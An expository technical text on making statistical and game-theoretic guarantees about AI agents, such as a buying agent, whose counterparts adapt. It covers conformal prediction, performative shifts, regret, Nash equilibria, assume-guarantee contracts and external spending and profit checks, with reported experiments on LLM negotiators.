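# Behavioral guarantees for AI agents among strategic, adaptive counterparts

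## Why a counterpart that learns can break a statistical guarantee

A behavioral guarantee is a promise about an AI agent's future conduct or results. The agent's developer or operator makes it before deployment and states the assumptions behind it. Two examples are "the agent will never pay more than 500 euros" and "the agent's delivery forecasts will be right nine times out of ten". The spending cap depends only on what the agent does, while the forecast also depends on the agent's counterparts, the other parties, human or machine, whose choices affect its results, such as suppliers, rival bidders or another company's negotiating software.

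Most statistical guarantees assume that future cases will resemble past ones. This is often reasonable for blood samples or machine parts, which do not react to how people analyse them, but much less so for an adaptive counterpart, whose next choice may depend on everything it has seen the agent do. The agent's policy (the rule it uses to choose an action based on what it has observed) then becomes one of the causes of the data.

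### A buffer from 99 past delays

Suppose a company's buying agent closes one contract a day with suppliers that each run a learning agent. Deliveries often come late, so the company wants a buffer of enough days to cover nine deliveries out of ten. It has records of 99 past contracts, from a period when it kept no fixed buffer and complained about every late delivery.

Conformal prediction uses past prediction errors to build a range that contains the next outcome with a chosen probability. The simplest variant, split conformal prediction, uses one set of data to fit the prediction model and a separate set to measure its errors.

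1. Fix a prediction rule without looking at the 99 records. The agent's rule is as crude as possible: every delivery arrives on the promised date.
2. Score each record by how far the prediction was off. With this rule the score is simply the number of days late.
3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest and take the one at position ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉, where n is the number of records, α is the error rate the company accepts, and the brackets mean rounding up. Here that is 0.9 × 100, so the agent takes the 90th smallest delay, which is 6 days.
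4. Predict that the next delay will be at most 6 days, and plan with a six-day buffer.

A delivery later than the predicted range is a miss, and coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside the range. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates prove in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) that the next delay falls inside the range with probability at least 90%, whatever the distribution of delays and however bad the prediction rule. A bad rule means the company needs a longer buffer, but it does not lower coverage below 90%.

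The proof needs one assumption, exchangeability, which means that past and future cases could come in any order without changing their joint probability. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy it, but so do some dependent cases. If a bad year at the port raises all 100 delays by a similar amount, the delays are correlated but may still be exchangeable. A steady upward trend breaks the assumption because later delays then tend to be longer than earlier ones.

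If the delays are exchangeable, the new delay is equally likely to hold any rank from 1 to 100 when ranked with the 99 old ones. It stays within the buffer if it ranks among the lowest 90, which has a 90% chance. Ties, which are common when delays are recorded in whole days, can only raise that chance. The formula includes the "+ 1" because the new case counts too. With fewer than nine records, the required position is therefore beyond the end of the list, and no finite buffer carries a 90% guarantee.

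The 90% is also an average, both over the sets of 99 records the company might have collected and over kinds of delivery. For independent delays without ties, Angelopoulos and colleagues give the exact distribution of the coverage that a particular set of records yields. With 99 records, its standard deviation is about 3 percentage points, so an unlucky company could hold a buffer that covers only 85% of deliveries. A buffer can also cover deliveries from domestic suppliers nearly always and those from overseas suppliers far less often, and still cover 90% of deliveries overall.

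### How the suppliers undo it

The suppliers' agents never see the number six, but they see that deliveries five or six days late no longer lead to complaints or lost orders. They begin to schedule this company's deliveries later so they can send trucks to stricter customers first.

Suppose every delivery now arrives two days later than it would have before. If 70 of the 99 old delays were four days or less, coverage falls from about 90% to about 70%. The theorem is still true, but it no longer applies, because the delays under the new buffer and the delays from before it can't be treated as one randomly shuffled set.

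Recalculating the buffer does not obviously help. With 99 fresh records, the 90th smallest delay is eight days, so the company adopts an eight-day buffer, and the suppliers then learn that they can be eight days late without consequence. *Performative prediction* is the study of predictions that change what they predict. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, describes this as a two-step cycle in which someone optimizes a model and deploying it shifts the data for which it was optimal. Retraining on the new data starts the cycle again. Whether the buffer eventually stabilizes depends on how strongly the suppliers react, a question for methods that recalibrate after each change of policy.

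The same loop appears in robotics. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) considers a self-driving car that uses conformal prediction to draw a safety radius around a pedestrian's expected path. The car's plan depends on the radius, the radius depends on the pedestrian's behavior, and that behavior depends on the car's plan. Records of people crossing in front of a slow car are therefore not exchangeable with crossings in front of an accelerating one. Planning for every path a pedestrian could possibly take would avoid the loop, but the car would drive very cautiously.

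None of this requires ill will. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that predicts a high risk of default and therefore charges the borrower a high interest rate, which makes default more likely even though the borrower is not trying to manipulate the prediction.

### Drift, responses to a policy, responses to a move

"The data changed" can mean several things, and the available remedies differ greatly depending on which is meant. One way to separate them is to imagine that the company keeps its six-day buffer for a whole year.

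Exogenous drift is change that does not depend on what the agent does. A dock strike or a hard winter, for example, lengthens delays whether the buffer is two days or twenty. Such drift can ruin coverage as thoroughly as a clever supplier can, and it may last all year, but the company did not cause it and cannot stop it by choosing another buffer.

A policy-induced shift is a change in counterparts' behavior caused by a change in the agent's own policy. Perdomo and colleagues model it with a *distribution map*, a function that assigns to each deployed model the distribution of data that results from using it. In the buying case, the map assigns one distribution of delays to "no buffer", another to "six days" and another to "eight days". Their map stays fixed over time, so deploying the same model twice produces the same distribution twice. Once the suppliers have adjusted to the six-day buffer,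 the delays under it can be exchangeable with one another, and a fresh calibration describes them correctly as long as the company does not act on it by changing the buffer.

Counterparts take time to adjust in practice, so Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, let the response depend on the current state of the population as well as on the deployed model. This captures groups that learn at different speeds. A large supplier with its own analysts might react to a new buffer within a week and a small haulier within three months, and records collected between those points describe neither the old situation nor the new one. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) also allows the data to depend on every model deployed so far. Its example is a music platform, where listeners' behavior reflects the whole history of recommendations.

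Change is hardest to handle when the counterpart responds to each individual move. For example, a supplier's agent may check the buyer's latest reaction before scheduling the next delivery. It delivers late until the buyer complains, is punctual for a week, then delivers late again. Keeping the buffer constant for a year may not stop this, because the supplier is responding to complaints and orders as they happen. There may then be no stable distribution to estimate, and so no meaningful probability of a miss tomorrow.

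A guarantee over the whole run is still possible. *The Relationship between No-Regret Learning and Online Conformal Prediction* (Ramalingam, Kiyani and Roth, 2025) defines coverage in such settings as the share of rounds, over an arbitrary sequence, in which the outcome fell inside the range. Across 1,000 contracts, about 900 deliveries should arrive within their buffers. Methods that adjust the range after every outcome can achieve this for any sequence, including one affected by strikes or by slow responses to a new policy. However, the guarantee doesn't control when the 100 misses occur, so they may all fall in the month when they harm the company most.

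An operator who sees only a rising count of misses cannot tell whether a strike or a supplier's learning agent delayed the trucks. The operator needs other evidence, such as whether buyers with a different policy have similar delays, or whether the delays change when the company deliberately changes its own policy.

### The suppliers' side of the table

Distributions describe what suppliers do, and game theory helps explain why by adding their interests. A game lists the players, the actions open to each, and each player's payoff (a number for how good the result is) for every combination of actions. In a small version of the buying case, the agent chooses a buffer and a supplier chooses a delay, each of 2, 6 or 10 days. Each cell of the table shows the agent's payoff, then the supplier's.

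| | Delay of 2 days | Delay of 6 days | Delay of 10 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Buffer of 2 days** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **Buffer of 6 days** | 2, 1 | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Buffer of 10 days** | 1, 1 | 1, 2 | 1, 3 |

Longer buffers raise the agent's storage costs, later deliveries save the supplier money, and both earn nothing if there is a miss. A player's best response is the action that earns it the most, given what the other player does. Against a six-day buffer, the supplier earns 1, 2 or 0 depending on how late it delivers, and its best response is to deliver six days late. In the table, the supplier can deliver on exactly that day. A real supplier that aims for day six sometimes delivers on day eight, so it causes more misses even though it doesn't want to.

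A mixed strategy chooses among actions at random with fixed probabilities. If the agent chooses the 2-day or the 10-day buffer with equal probability, the supplier's expected payoff is 1 from a delay of two days, 1 from six days and 1.5 from ten, so it delivers ten days late. The agent's average payoff is then 0.5. Randomizing makes an agent harder to predict, but the agent can still do badly if the probabilities are poorly chosen.

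In a Nash equilibrium, every player's strategy is a best response to the others'. This game has three equilibria in which nobody randomizes, one for each case where buffer and delay match. The agent prefers the equilibrium at two days and the supplier prefers the one at ten, but the definition doesn't determine which they reach. An equilibrium can also be hard to compute. Hartline (2026) explains in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* that, under standard assumptions, no algorithm finds one in reasonable time in every two-player game. A guarantee that begins "if all parties play a Nash equilibrium" therefore assumes a lot about the counterparts.

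Haggling over the price of a single item is a zero-sum game, because whatever one side gains, the other loses. The buffer game is general-sum, meaning that the payoffs need not cancel, and a miss hurts both players. This difference affects how much caution makes sense. In a zero-sum game, a counterpart that pursues its own interest also does the agent as much harm as it can. In the buffer game, a supplier that knows about a two-day buffer has no reason to deliver on day ten, so an agent that prepares for a day-ten delivery pays for storage it may not need.

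Since the company signs a contract every day, the players are in a repeated game, in which they play the same small game many times and each can base today's action on everything that happened before. They can therefore complain, hold grudges, reward good behavior and learn.

### External and swap regret

A company can use regret to judge an agent that has played many rounds against a counterpart it could not predict. Regret is the payoff an alternative would have earned minus the payoff the agent earned. In *Learning, Regret minimization, and Equilibria*, Blum and Mansour imagine selling a decision algorithm to a client who later complains that some simple alternative would have done better. Definitions of regret differ in which alternatives the client may cite.

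Six rounds of the buffer game are enough to show this.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier's delay | 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 10 | 10 | |
| Agent's buffer | 2 | 2 | 10 | 10 | 6 | 6 | |
| Agent's payoff | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | **8** |
| Payoff of always 2 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Payoff of always 6 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Payoff of always 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 |

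External regret compares what the agent earned with what the best single action would have earned if used in every round, with the supplier's delays unchanged. The best fixed buffer is six days, which would have earned 8. The agent also earned 8, so its external regret is 0.

Swap regret supports a more specific complaint, such as Blum and Mansour's example, "every time you bought IBM, you should have bought Microsoft". For each action, the client looks only at the rounds in which the agent used it and replaces it with the best single substitute for those rounds. The 2-day buffer was right in both rounds where the agent used it. Where the agent chose 10 days, a 6-day buffer would have earned 4 points instead of 2. Where it chose 6 days, a 10-day buffer would have earned 2 instead of 0. These substitutions raise the total from 8 to 12, so the swap regret is 4, or two thirds of a point per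 round.

Let u(a, t) be the payoff that action a would have earned in round t, and a(t) the action the agent took. External regret is the maximum of Σ u(a, t) − Σ u(a(t), t) over all single actions a. Swap regret is the maximum of Σ u(f(a(t)), t) − Σ u(a(t), t) over all replacement rules f, where each rule assigns a substitute to every action. Swap regret is never smaller than external regret, because replacing every action with the same one, such as "six days", is also a replacement rule.

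The gap of 4 reflects a real error: the agent changed its buffer at the right moments, but in the last four rounds it changed to the wrong one. A comparison with fixed buffers cannot detect this error. A counterpart can sometimes exploit what that comparison misses, so the choice between the two measures matters when a company picks a learning rule.

A learning rule has vanishing regret if its average regret per round falls to zero as the number of rounds grows, whatever the sequence of payoffs. Hartline shows that no deterministic rule achieves this. A counterpart that can predict the agent's next action can make that action worth 0 and every other action worth 1, which keeps the average external regret at one half or more. Randomizing solves the problem. For one of the standard rules, a single random draw at the start is enough if the payoffs were fixed in advance, but the proof for an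 adaptive counterpart needs a new draw in every round.

An agent with low regret can still have poor coverage when conditions are not stable. Suppose the agent scores its buffers with a loss that weights each day a buffer is too short nine times as heavily as each day it is too long. Ramalingam and colleagues show that low external regret on this loss implies roughly 90% coverage if the delays are independent draws from one distribution and the agent sets each buffer without using the details of the contract. Against an arbitrary sequence of delays, low external regret guarantees no useful coverage. Low swap regret does guarantee it under a mild smoothness condition, and the coverage then holds separately for each buffer length the agent uses.

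Both kinds of regret are calculated with the supplier's moves held fixed. In the table, "always 2" scores nothing in the last two rounds because the delays were ten days, but a supplier that had faced a two-day buffer from the start would have had good reason to deliver sooner.

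## Stating what is promised and against whom

Suppose a vendor offers the company a new buying agent that "behaves acceptably in 95% of negotiations". Nobody could prove this claim wrong, because the vendor hasn't specified what counts as acceptable, which set of negotiations the 95% is calculated from, or which suppliers it covers. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that an agent that always fails on the same few tasks can have the same mean success rate as one that fails at random.

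The sentence can be true or false only if the vendor specifies the quantity it bounds, the probability or average behind the 95%, the counterparts it covers, what those counterparts can observe, and who commits first.

### What the promise bounds

A promise can limit the agent's own actions, such as the prices it offers, or its prediction errors, such as deliveries that fall outside the buffer. It can also guarantee the agent a minimum payoff, or limit harm to others, such as revealing one supplier's prices to a rival. An agent can obey every spending rule and still lose money on every contract, so the vendor has to choose which of these to promise.

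Even a promise about the agent's own actions usually needs a probability, because a language model can act differently on two runs of the same prompt. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) recommends stating safety properties with a probability, but only one of the studies it includes does so.

*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) says that an agent *(p, δ, k)-satisfies* its contract if it meets two conditions. With probability at least p, it breaks no hard rule at any turn of a session. Also with probability at least p, whenever the share of soft rules it keeps falls below 1 − δ, it recovers within k turns. Keeping the hard rules for a whole session is much harder than keeping them at a single turn. An agent that keeps them with 95% probability at each of 20 independent turns has only a 36% chance of keeping them throughout the session.

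Both probabilities assume that the session's starting state meets certain preconditions. A supplier that has learned which arguments make the agent overpay can satisfy those preconditions and still push the true probability below p. So the definition fixes the quantity and the unit, but the vendor must still specify the class of suppliers the guarantee covers.

A guarantee about harm must cover severity as well as frequency. Rabanser and colleagues combine the two in a safety score. They multiply the probability of a violation by its average severity, where a minor violation counts 0.25 and a grave one counts 1, and subtract the result from 1. An agent with minor violations in 16% of its tasks gets the same score, 0.96, as one with grave violations in 4%. A company that cares about the difference needs separate limits on frequency and severity.

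### What the 95% is a share of

"Acceptable" here means that the delivery arrives within the agent's buffer. The 95% can still be read in several ways. The last row of the table also changes which quantity is bounded. In the other four situations, the agent also pays more than 500 euros on every tenth contract.

| Reading | Statement | A situation in which only this reading holds |
|---|---|---|
| Random supplier | The first delivery from a supplier picked at random from the company's list arrives within the buffer with probability at least 95%. | Of 100 suppliers, 95 are always punctual and five never are. The five are cheap and get half the orders. |
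| Long run | At least 95 of the first 100 deliveries arrive within the buffer. | One of ten suppliers is always late, and the company gives it only contracts 96 to 100. |
| Each supplier | For every supplier, at least 19 of its first 20 deliveries arrive within the buffer. | Each of 100 suppliers is late only on its first contract. The company's first 100 contracts go to 100 different suppliers. |
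| Next delivery | Before every order, given everything that has happened so far, the next delivery will arrive within the buffer with probability at least 95%. | Ten of 100 suppliers are always late. Each time, the agent picks one of them with probability 5% and a punctual one otherwise. By bad luck, seven of the first 100 deliveries are late. |
| Own spending | The agent pays at most 500 euros on at least 95% of contracts. | The agent never pays more than 500 euros, but every delivery is late. |

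The bad luck in the "next delivery" row is common. If each delivery has a 5% chance of a miss, 100 deliveries will include more than five misses about 38% of the time.

*Adaptive Conformal Inference through the Lens of Blackwell Approachability* (Principato and Stoltz, 2026) describes a different weakness in the long-run reading. An agent can achieve exactly the promised coverage with useless predictions, by predicting the widest possible range 95% of the time and an empty range the other 5%.

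Companies often want a guarantee for each supplier when their data support only a guarantee for a randomly chosen supplier. In *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data*, Lee, Barber and Willett (2023) study records that come in groups, such as several deliveries from each supplier. With independent repeated measurements, they can guarantee what they call second-moment coverage, which controls the miss rates for particular kinds of case more tightly than the usual average guarantee does. The resulting range is wider, mainly when the prediction model fits badly.

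A supplier with only a few recorded deliveries falls between a stranger and a known partner. *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (2026) covers the next observation from such a partly observed group, but the coverage holds on average and is not guaranteed for that particular supplier.

### Which counterparts the promise admits

An *assume-guarantee contract* is a standard way for engineers to attach conditions to a promise. The assumption A describes the environment, and the guarantee G describes what the component does in it. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) applies these contracts to the sequence of tool calls an agent makes. The agent fulfills the contract if, in every possible run, G holds or A fails. So if a supplier violates A, the agent can do anything without breaching the contract.

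The table lists common assumptions about counterparts, roughly from narrow to wide.

| Admitted class | What the counterparts may do | Example | What the agent can aim for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed population | Act without regard to the agent's policy | Suppliers with truck schedules set a year ahead | A probability for the next case, based on past records |
| Bounded response to policy changes | Change their behavior by a limited amount when the policy changes | One more day of buffer delays deliveries by at most half a day | A probability that allows for the shift |
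| Limited memory | React to the last k rounds only | A supplier that is late unless the buyer complained last time | A nearly best payoff after a learning period |
| Known learning rule | Use the whole history, but in a known way | A supplier whose software has low regret | A payoff calculated from the rule |
| Anything at all | Choose any sequence of moves | Suppliers that pool their records to cause as many misses as possible | Long-run coverage, or a payoff floor |

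The order is rough because the classes are not strictly nested. For example, a supplier that holds a grudge for two rounds has limited memory but may not follow any learning rule the agent's designer knows.

### From exchangeable to adversarial data on one scale

Widening the class of counterparts can make a goal unachievable. *Opportunistic Approachability and Generalized No-Regret Problems* (Bernstein, Mannor and Shimkin, 2014) gives a small example. The agent and its counterpart each choose 0 or 1. The agent earns 2 if both choose 0, loses 2 if both choose 1, and earns nothing otherwise. Its goal is a long-run average of either at least 1 or at most −1.

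If the counterpart chooses 0 with a fixed probability, the agent succeeds by always playing the counterpart's more frequent choice. But a counterpart that chooses 0 whenever the average is negative, and 1 otherwise, brings the average back to zero. Bernstein and colleagues look for strategies that exploit limits on the counterpart's play without knowing those limits in advance.

Principato and Stoltz apply this idea to conformal prediction. In the buying case, the 99 old delays divide all possible delays into 100 intervals, and a new delay falls into one of them. Let qₜ be the probabilities of the 100 intervals in round t, given everything that has happened so far, and let Q be a set of such distributions. The counterpart is *Q-restricted* if its average distance from Q vanishes in the long run:

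(1/T) Σ d(qₜ, Q) → 0 as T → ∞.

If delays are exchangeable, each interval has probability 1%, so Q contains only the uniform distribution. At the other extreme, the suppliers can behave however they like, and Q contains every distribution.

The position on the scale determines how short the agent's buffer can be while keeping 90% coverage. For exchangeable delays, the long-run average buffer is at most the 91st smallest old delay, one place above the buffer from split conformal prediction. The same limit holds for almost exchangeable delays, where "almost" here means that the 100 probabilities differ from 1% by less than one percentage point in total. If the suppliers move to a new distribution and stay there, the average buffer generally settles at the shortest old delay that covers 90% of the new ones. If the suppliers are unrestricted, the only limit on the average buffer is the longest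 possible delay.

One strategy achieves all of this without knowing Q. Before each delivery, it forecasts the probability that the delay will fall in each of the 100 intervals, then chooses the shortest buffer that would miss at most 10% of the time if the forecast were right. The forecasts have to be calibrated, meaning that over the rounds with similar forecasts, delays fall in each interval about as often as forecast.

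Long-run coverage holds everywhere on the scale, so the vendor can promise it without assuming anything about the suppliers. To promise short buffers, the vendor has to make a claim about Q, which the company can only test as deliveries come in. Q also reflects how suppliers treat this particular agent, so another policy might have led to a different Q.

These results hold in the limit, but companies sign finitely many contracts. Marinov, Mohri and colleagues (2026) show in *Efficient Opportunistic Approachability* that the definition does not carry over directly to the finite case. In their counterexample, the counterpart always plays 1, the point where the ideal response switches from −1 to 1. A set Q just below 1 and another just above it are both within a tiny distance of this play, but they require opposite average payoffs, and no agent can achieve both.

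They therefore require every move, or all but a small share of moves, to lie in Q. For the stricter version, they give an efficient algorithm whose distance from its target shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/4), so halving the distance takes 16 times as many rounds. This is still much faster than standard calibrated forecasting, where the number of rounds grows exponentially with the dimension of the counterpart's action set and would be far too large with 100 intervals.

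### What counterparts observe and who commits first

A supplier may see only the buyer's complaints, or every past buffer, or the agent's source code. What suppliers know doesn't matter if a promise holds whatever they do. It matters when the promise relies on suppliers pursuing their own interests, and the agent can then benefit from suppliers knowing more. In the buffer game from the previous section, a supplier that knows about a two-day buffer delivers on day two, and the agent earns 3. A supplier that wrongly expects a ten-day buffer delivers on day ten, and both earn nothing.

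The order of commitment also matters. If the supplier commits first and chooses day ten, the agent's best response is a ten-day buffer, which earns it only 1.

*Learning to Play Against Unknown Opponents* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider, 2025) studies an agent that commits to an entire learning algorithm. The counterpart knows the algorithm and chooses the sequence of moves that earns it the most over the whole run. The agent knows only a probability distribution over the counterpart's possible payoffs, so its designer can aim for a high payoff either on average over these possibilities or in the worst case among them. The setting excludes a counterpart that would accept a lower payoff just to hurt the agent.

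With all four parts, the vendor's sentence could become: "If the company picks a supplier at random from its list of 1 March, the first delivery will arrive within the agent's six-day buffer with a probability of at least 95%, provided the suppliers schedule it before they learn of the buffer." This promise is much narrower than the original, but evidence can count against it.

### Criteria for learning among other learners

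A vendor may not want to bet on a single class of counterparts. In *New Criteria and a New Algorithm for Learning in Multi-Agent Systems*, Powers and Shoham (2005) propose three criteria that an agent should meet together in a two-player repeated game:

- *Targeted optimality*: against any member of a chosen target class, the agent's average payoff is at most ε below what the best response to that counterpart would earn.
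- *Safety*: against any counterpart, it is at most ε below the security value, the highest average payoff the agent can secure whatever the counterpart does.
- *Compatibility*: against a copy of itself, it is at most ε below the agent's payoff in its least favorable Nash equilibrium. Equilibria that another equilibrium improves on for one player, at no cost to the other, do not count.

The criteria must hold with probability at least 1 − δ once the game has lasted more than T₀ rounds, where T₀ is at most polynomial in 1/ε and 1/δ.

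In the buffer game, targeted optimality requires a payoff of nearly 3 against a supplier that always delivers on day two. Safety requires nearly 1, which a ten-day buffer always earns. Compatibility requires only about 1, because the supplier prefers the ten-day equilibrium to any other, which keeps it on the list.

Compatibility can be a weak requirement, as the Prisoner's Dilemma shows. Each player earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 4 and the other player earns 0. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium of a single round, so two copies of an agent that always defects satisfy compatibility. *A general criterion and an algorithmic framework for learning in multi-agent systems* (Powers, Shoham and Vu, 2006) instead requires copies to reach an outcome where neither player could earn more without the other earning less. This rules out permanent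 defection, but the agent could still earn 1 in the buffer game.

The 2005 algorithm first explores to find out what kind of counterpart it faces, then picks a strategy, and plays cautiously whenever its average payoff falls below the security value. Powers and Shoham state their theorem only for stationary counterparts, which draw every action from the same distribution regardless of history. The required run length, T₀, is proportional to (b/ε)³/δ, where b is the range of payoffs, so halving ε multiplies T₀ by eight.

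A follow-up, *Learning against opponents with bounded memory*, extends the target class to counterparts that react to the last k rounds. The learning period then grows exponentially with k. The buffer game has nine possible outcomes per round, so a supplier that remembers five rounds can distinguish 59,049 histories. At one contract a day, seeing each of them once would take more than 160 years.

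A wide target class can also make targeted optimality impossible from the first round. Suppose one counterpart in the Prisoner's Dilemma cooperates until the agent defects once and then defects forever, while another cooperates until the agent *cooperates* once and then defects forever. As Powers and colleagues note, no agent can do as well as possible against both, because its first move makes one of them defect forever. They therefore compare the agent only with the best it can still achieve after an initial exploration period. Such a guarantee doesn't cover a company's loss if its agent drives away a good supplier during that period.

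Targeted optimality can also conflict with low external regret. Tit-for-tat cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. Against it, constant cooperation earns 3 per round and constant defection earns about 1, but only constant defection leaves no external regret. Regret measures that account for the counterpart's response address this conflict, but they are subject to their own impossibility results.

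Counterparts that know about an agent's safety guarantee can exploit it. In the game of Chicken, each player dares or yields. If both dare, each earns 0, and if both yield, each earns 2. If only one dares, it earns 4 and the other earns 1. Yielding always earns at least 1, which is the security value. A counterpart that knows the agent must earn at least this much can dare in every round, so the agent has to yield almost every time. Powers and colleagues conclude that two safe algorithms can never be in equilibrium with each other in this game, because either side would gain by switching to constant daring. A vendor that advertises its agent's safety guarantee gives counterparts the information they need to exploit it.

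## Limits the agent can keep whatever the counterpart does

A company can promise some things about its agent without knowing anything about the suppliers. The simplest are limits on the agent's own actions, enforced by an ordinary program that sits between the agent and the outside world.

### Checks outside the model

Suppose the buying agent can propose payments but cannot make them. A separate program holds the payment credentials and enforces three rules: no contract above 500 euros, no more than 20,000 euros in total this quarter, and only one order for each item on the shopping list. When the agent proposes to pay *a* euros for an item, the program looks up the total spent so far this quarter, *S*. It pays only if *a* ≤ 500, *S* + *a* ≤ 20,000 and the item has no order yet. After paying, it adds *a* to *S* and marks the item as ordered.

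The agent can't exceed its budget, whatever sequence of payments it proposes, because S starts at zero and the program never approves a payment that would take S above 20,000. A supplier that has studied the agent for a year may know exactly which argument makes it overpay, but that argument can change only what the agent proposes, because the program doesn't read arguments. The guarantee needs no past data and holds from the first contract onward. For an agent that sells, the one-order rule prevents double-selling, which means promising the same item to two buyers.

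The remaining assumptions are about the company's own system. Every payment must go through the program. If two copies of the agent request the last 200 euros at the same moment, and the program reads S twice before updating it, both payments go out. A supplier might quote in another currency or add a delivery fee that the price field leaves out. It might also suggest splitting an 800-euro order into two orders of 400, which gets around the price ceiling but not the total budget. And because the program can only block actions, it cannot guarantee that the agent will take one, such as answering suppliers on time.

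The price ceiling also doesn't ensure that a deal is good. If a part is worth 300 euros to the company, the agent can still pay 499, and a supplier that discovers the ceiling has an incentive to quote just below it.

### A verification layer in practice

Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, put a check of this kind between two language-model agents dividing 100 units each of two goods. One agent valued the first good at 2 per unit and the second at 1, and the other had the opposite values. Giving each agent all of the good it prefers produces the highest joint value, 400. Splitting both goods evenly produces 300, an efficiency of 75%.

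The layer sent back any message that broke the protocol, for example by changing the deadline or claiming more than 100% of a good. Albayaydh and Zhao ran 30 negotiations per condition with each of two Llama models. The efficiency figures cover only negotiations that the software recorded as agreements.

| | Free conversation | Fixed message format | Fixed format and check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, agreements | 90% | 100% | 100% |
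| Llama 3.1 8B, mean efficiency (standard deviation) | 0.753 (0.102) | 0.758 (0.152) | 0.782 (0.083) |
| Llama 4 Scout, agreements | 93% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 4 Scout, mean efficiency (standard deviation) | 0.761 (0.093) | 0.835 (0.066) | 0.828 (0.058) |

Albayaydh and Zhao read the smaller model's three failed free conversations and found that two were agreements their software had missed. The message format alone brought every negotiation to an agreement, so the check could not raise the agreement rate, but it did make the smaller model's results more even. For Llama 4 Scout, the drop from 0.066 to 0.058 is small enough to be due to chance with 30 negotiations.

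In the test, an agent can also give away every unit of both goods in its first offer without failing the format check, and the deal is 75% efficient, the same as an even split. Albayaydh and Zhao acknowledge that their layer can't detect misleading framing in a message that otherwise follows the format. They also didn't test it against a counterpart that was trying to mislead, since both sides ran the same model with the same kind of instructions.

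In a second experiment, three agents bid for an item worth 40 to one, 65 to another and 90 to the third, and the winner paid the second-highest bid. Under this rule, no bidder can do better than bidding its true value. The agent with the highest value won every time, but it bid exactly 90 in all 30 auctions when it ran on one model and in only one auction when it ran on the other. A check could detect this difference only if it had access to the item's value to the bidder.

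### Checking that a contract makes a profit

A company usually knows what a contract is worth to it, so it can add that value to the check. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, measured how often agents accept losing contracts without such a check. A seller whose units cost $30 each to make negotiated a quantity and a total payment with a buyer, who could resell each unit for $60 but didn't know exactly how many customers would want. Without a deal, both earned nothing. Liang and Xu prompted both agents to reject any offer that would lose them money.

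The full study has 9,840 negotiations between models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. In the main block of 2,160, each of nine models negotiated with a copy of itself. At least one side accepted an expected loss in 19.2% of the agreements between baseline models, 0.6% of those between mid-tier models and none between flagship models. Nearly all the cases came from two older models without a reasoning mode, GPT-4o-mini (36.2% of its agreements) and Qwen2.5-14B (20.0%).

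Buyers made most of the mistakes, perhaps because they overestimated how much of an order would sell. Suppose demand averages 80 units with a standard deviation of 10, and the buyer orders 80 units, each worth $60 if sold. Expected sales are only about 76 units, worth $4,561, because some units go unsold when demand is below 80 and there are no more to sell when demand is above 80. A buyer who assumes that all 80 will sell values the order at $4,800. Any payment between those two figures then looks profitable but loses money on average. A few lines of code can do this calculation before the agent is allowed to sign.

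Liang and Xu conclude that instructions in the prompt are enough for the stronger models. This is a fair description of their tests, but it doesn't support a guarantee. Zero failures in 720 flagship agreements is compatible with a true failure rate of about 0.4%. When flagship models from different companies negotiated with each other, three of 1,440 agreements lost money for one side, all with Alibaba's Qwen3-Max as the seller. A failure rate measured against copies of the same model can change with the counterpart. An external profit check gives the same protection against every counterpart, provided the demand forecast comes from the company and not from the supplier.

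### The security value

With a profit check in place, the agent's expected profit on each contract is at least zero. The security value, introduced above as a safety criterion, is the highest such floor available in a given game:

v = max over x of min over b of Σ x(a) u(a, b).

Here x(a) is the probability that the agent chooses action a, b is the counterpart's action, and u is the agent's payoff. The agent picks its probabilities first, and the counterpart then picks the action that hurts the agent most, so the security value is also called the *maximin*.

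In an example game, the agent has time to count the parts in a delivery or test them, but not both. The supplier can cheat by sending too few parts or faulty ones. The numbers are the agent's payoffs.

| | Too few parts | Faulty parts |
|---|---|---|
| **Count** | 4 | 0 |
| **Test** | 1 | 3 |

An agent that always counts may earn 0, and one that always tests may earn only 1. If it counts with probability x, it earns 4x + 1(1 − x) = 1 + 3x on average when parts are missing, and 3(1 − x) = 3 − 3x when they are faulty. The first amount rises with x and the second falls, so the lower of the two is highest where they are equal, at x = 1/3. Both are then 2, which is the security value. This average holds even if the supplier knows that the agent counts a third of deliveries, as long as it can't predict which ones.

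This floor is guaranteed whatever the supplier's motives, as long as the table is complete. If the supplier finds a way to cheat that the table leaves out, the floor may not hold.

If the game is zero-sum, John von Neumann's minimax theorem implies that the supplier can also keep the agent from averaging more than 2, which it does by choosing each kind of cheating half the time. A cautious agent therefore gives up nothing against a perfect opponent. In a general-sum game, caution can mean giving up nearly all the payoff the agent could otherwise get.

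In Liang and Xu's negotiations, either side can refuse every offer, so no strategy can guarantee the buyer more than zero profit, and the buyer can guarantee zero by walking away. With average demand of 80 units, however, the best contract creates about $2,161 of expected profit for the two sides to share. A buying agent that never buys anything keeps its guarantee but earns the company none of that profit.

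### Risking only what the counterpart has given away

Even in a zero-sum game, the agent may want more than the security value when the supplier plays badly. It can try to get more by predicting what the supplier will do and choosing the best response, but the supplier may be playing badly on purpose to draw the agent into a move it can exploit.

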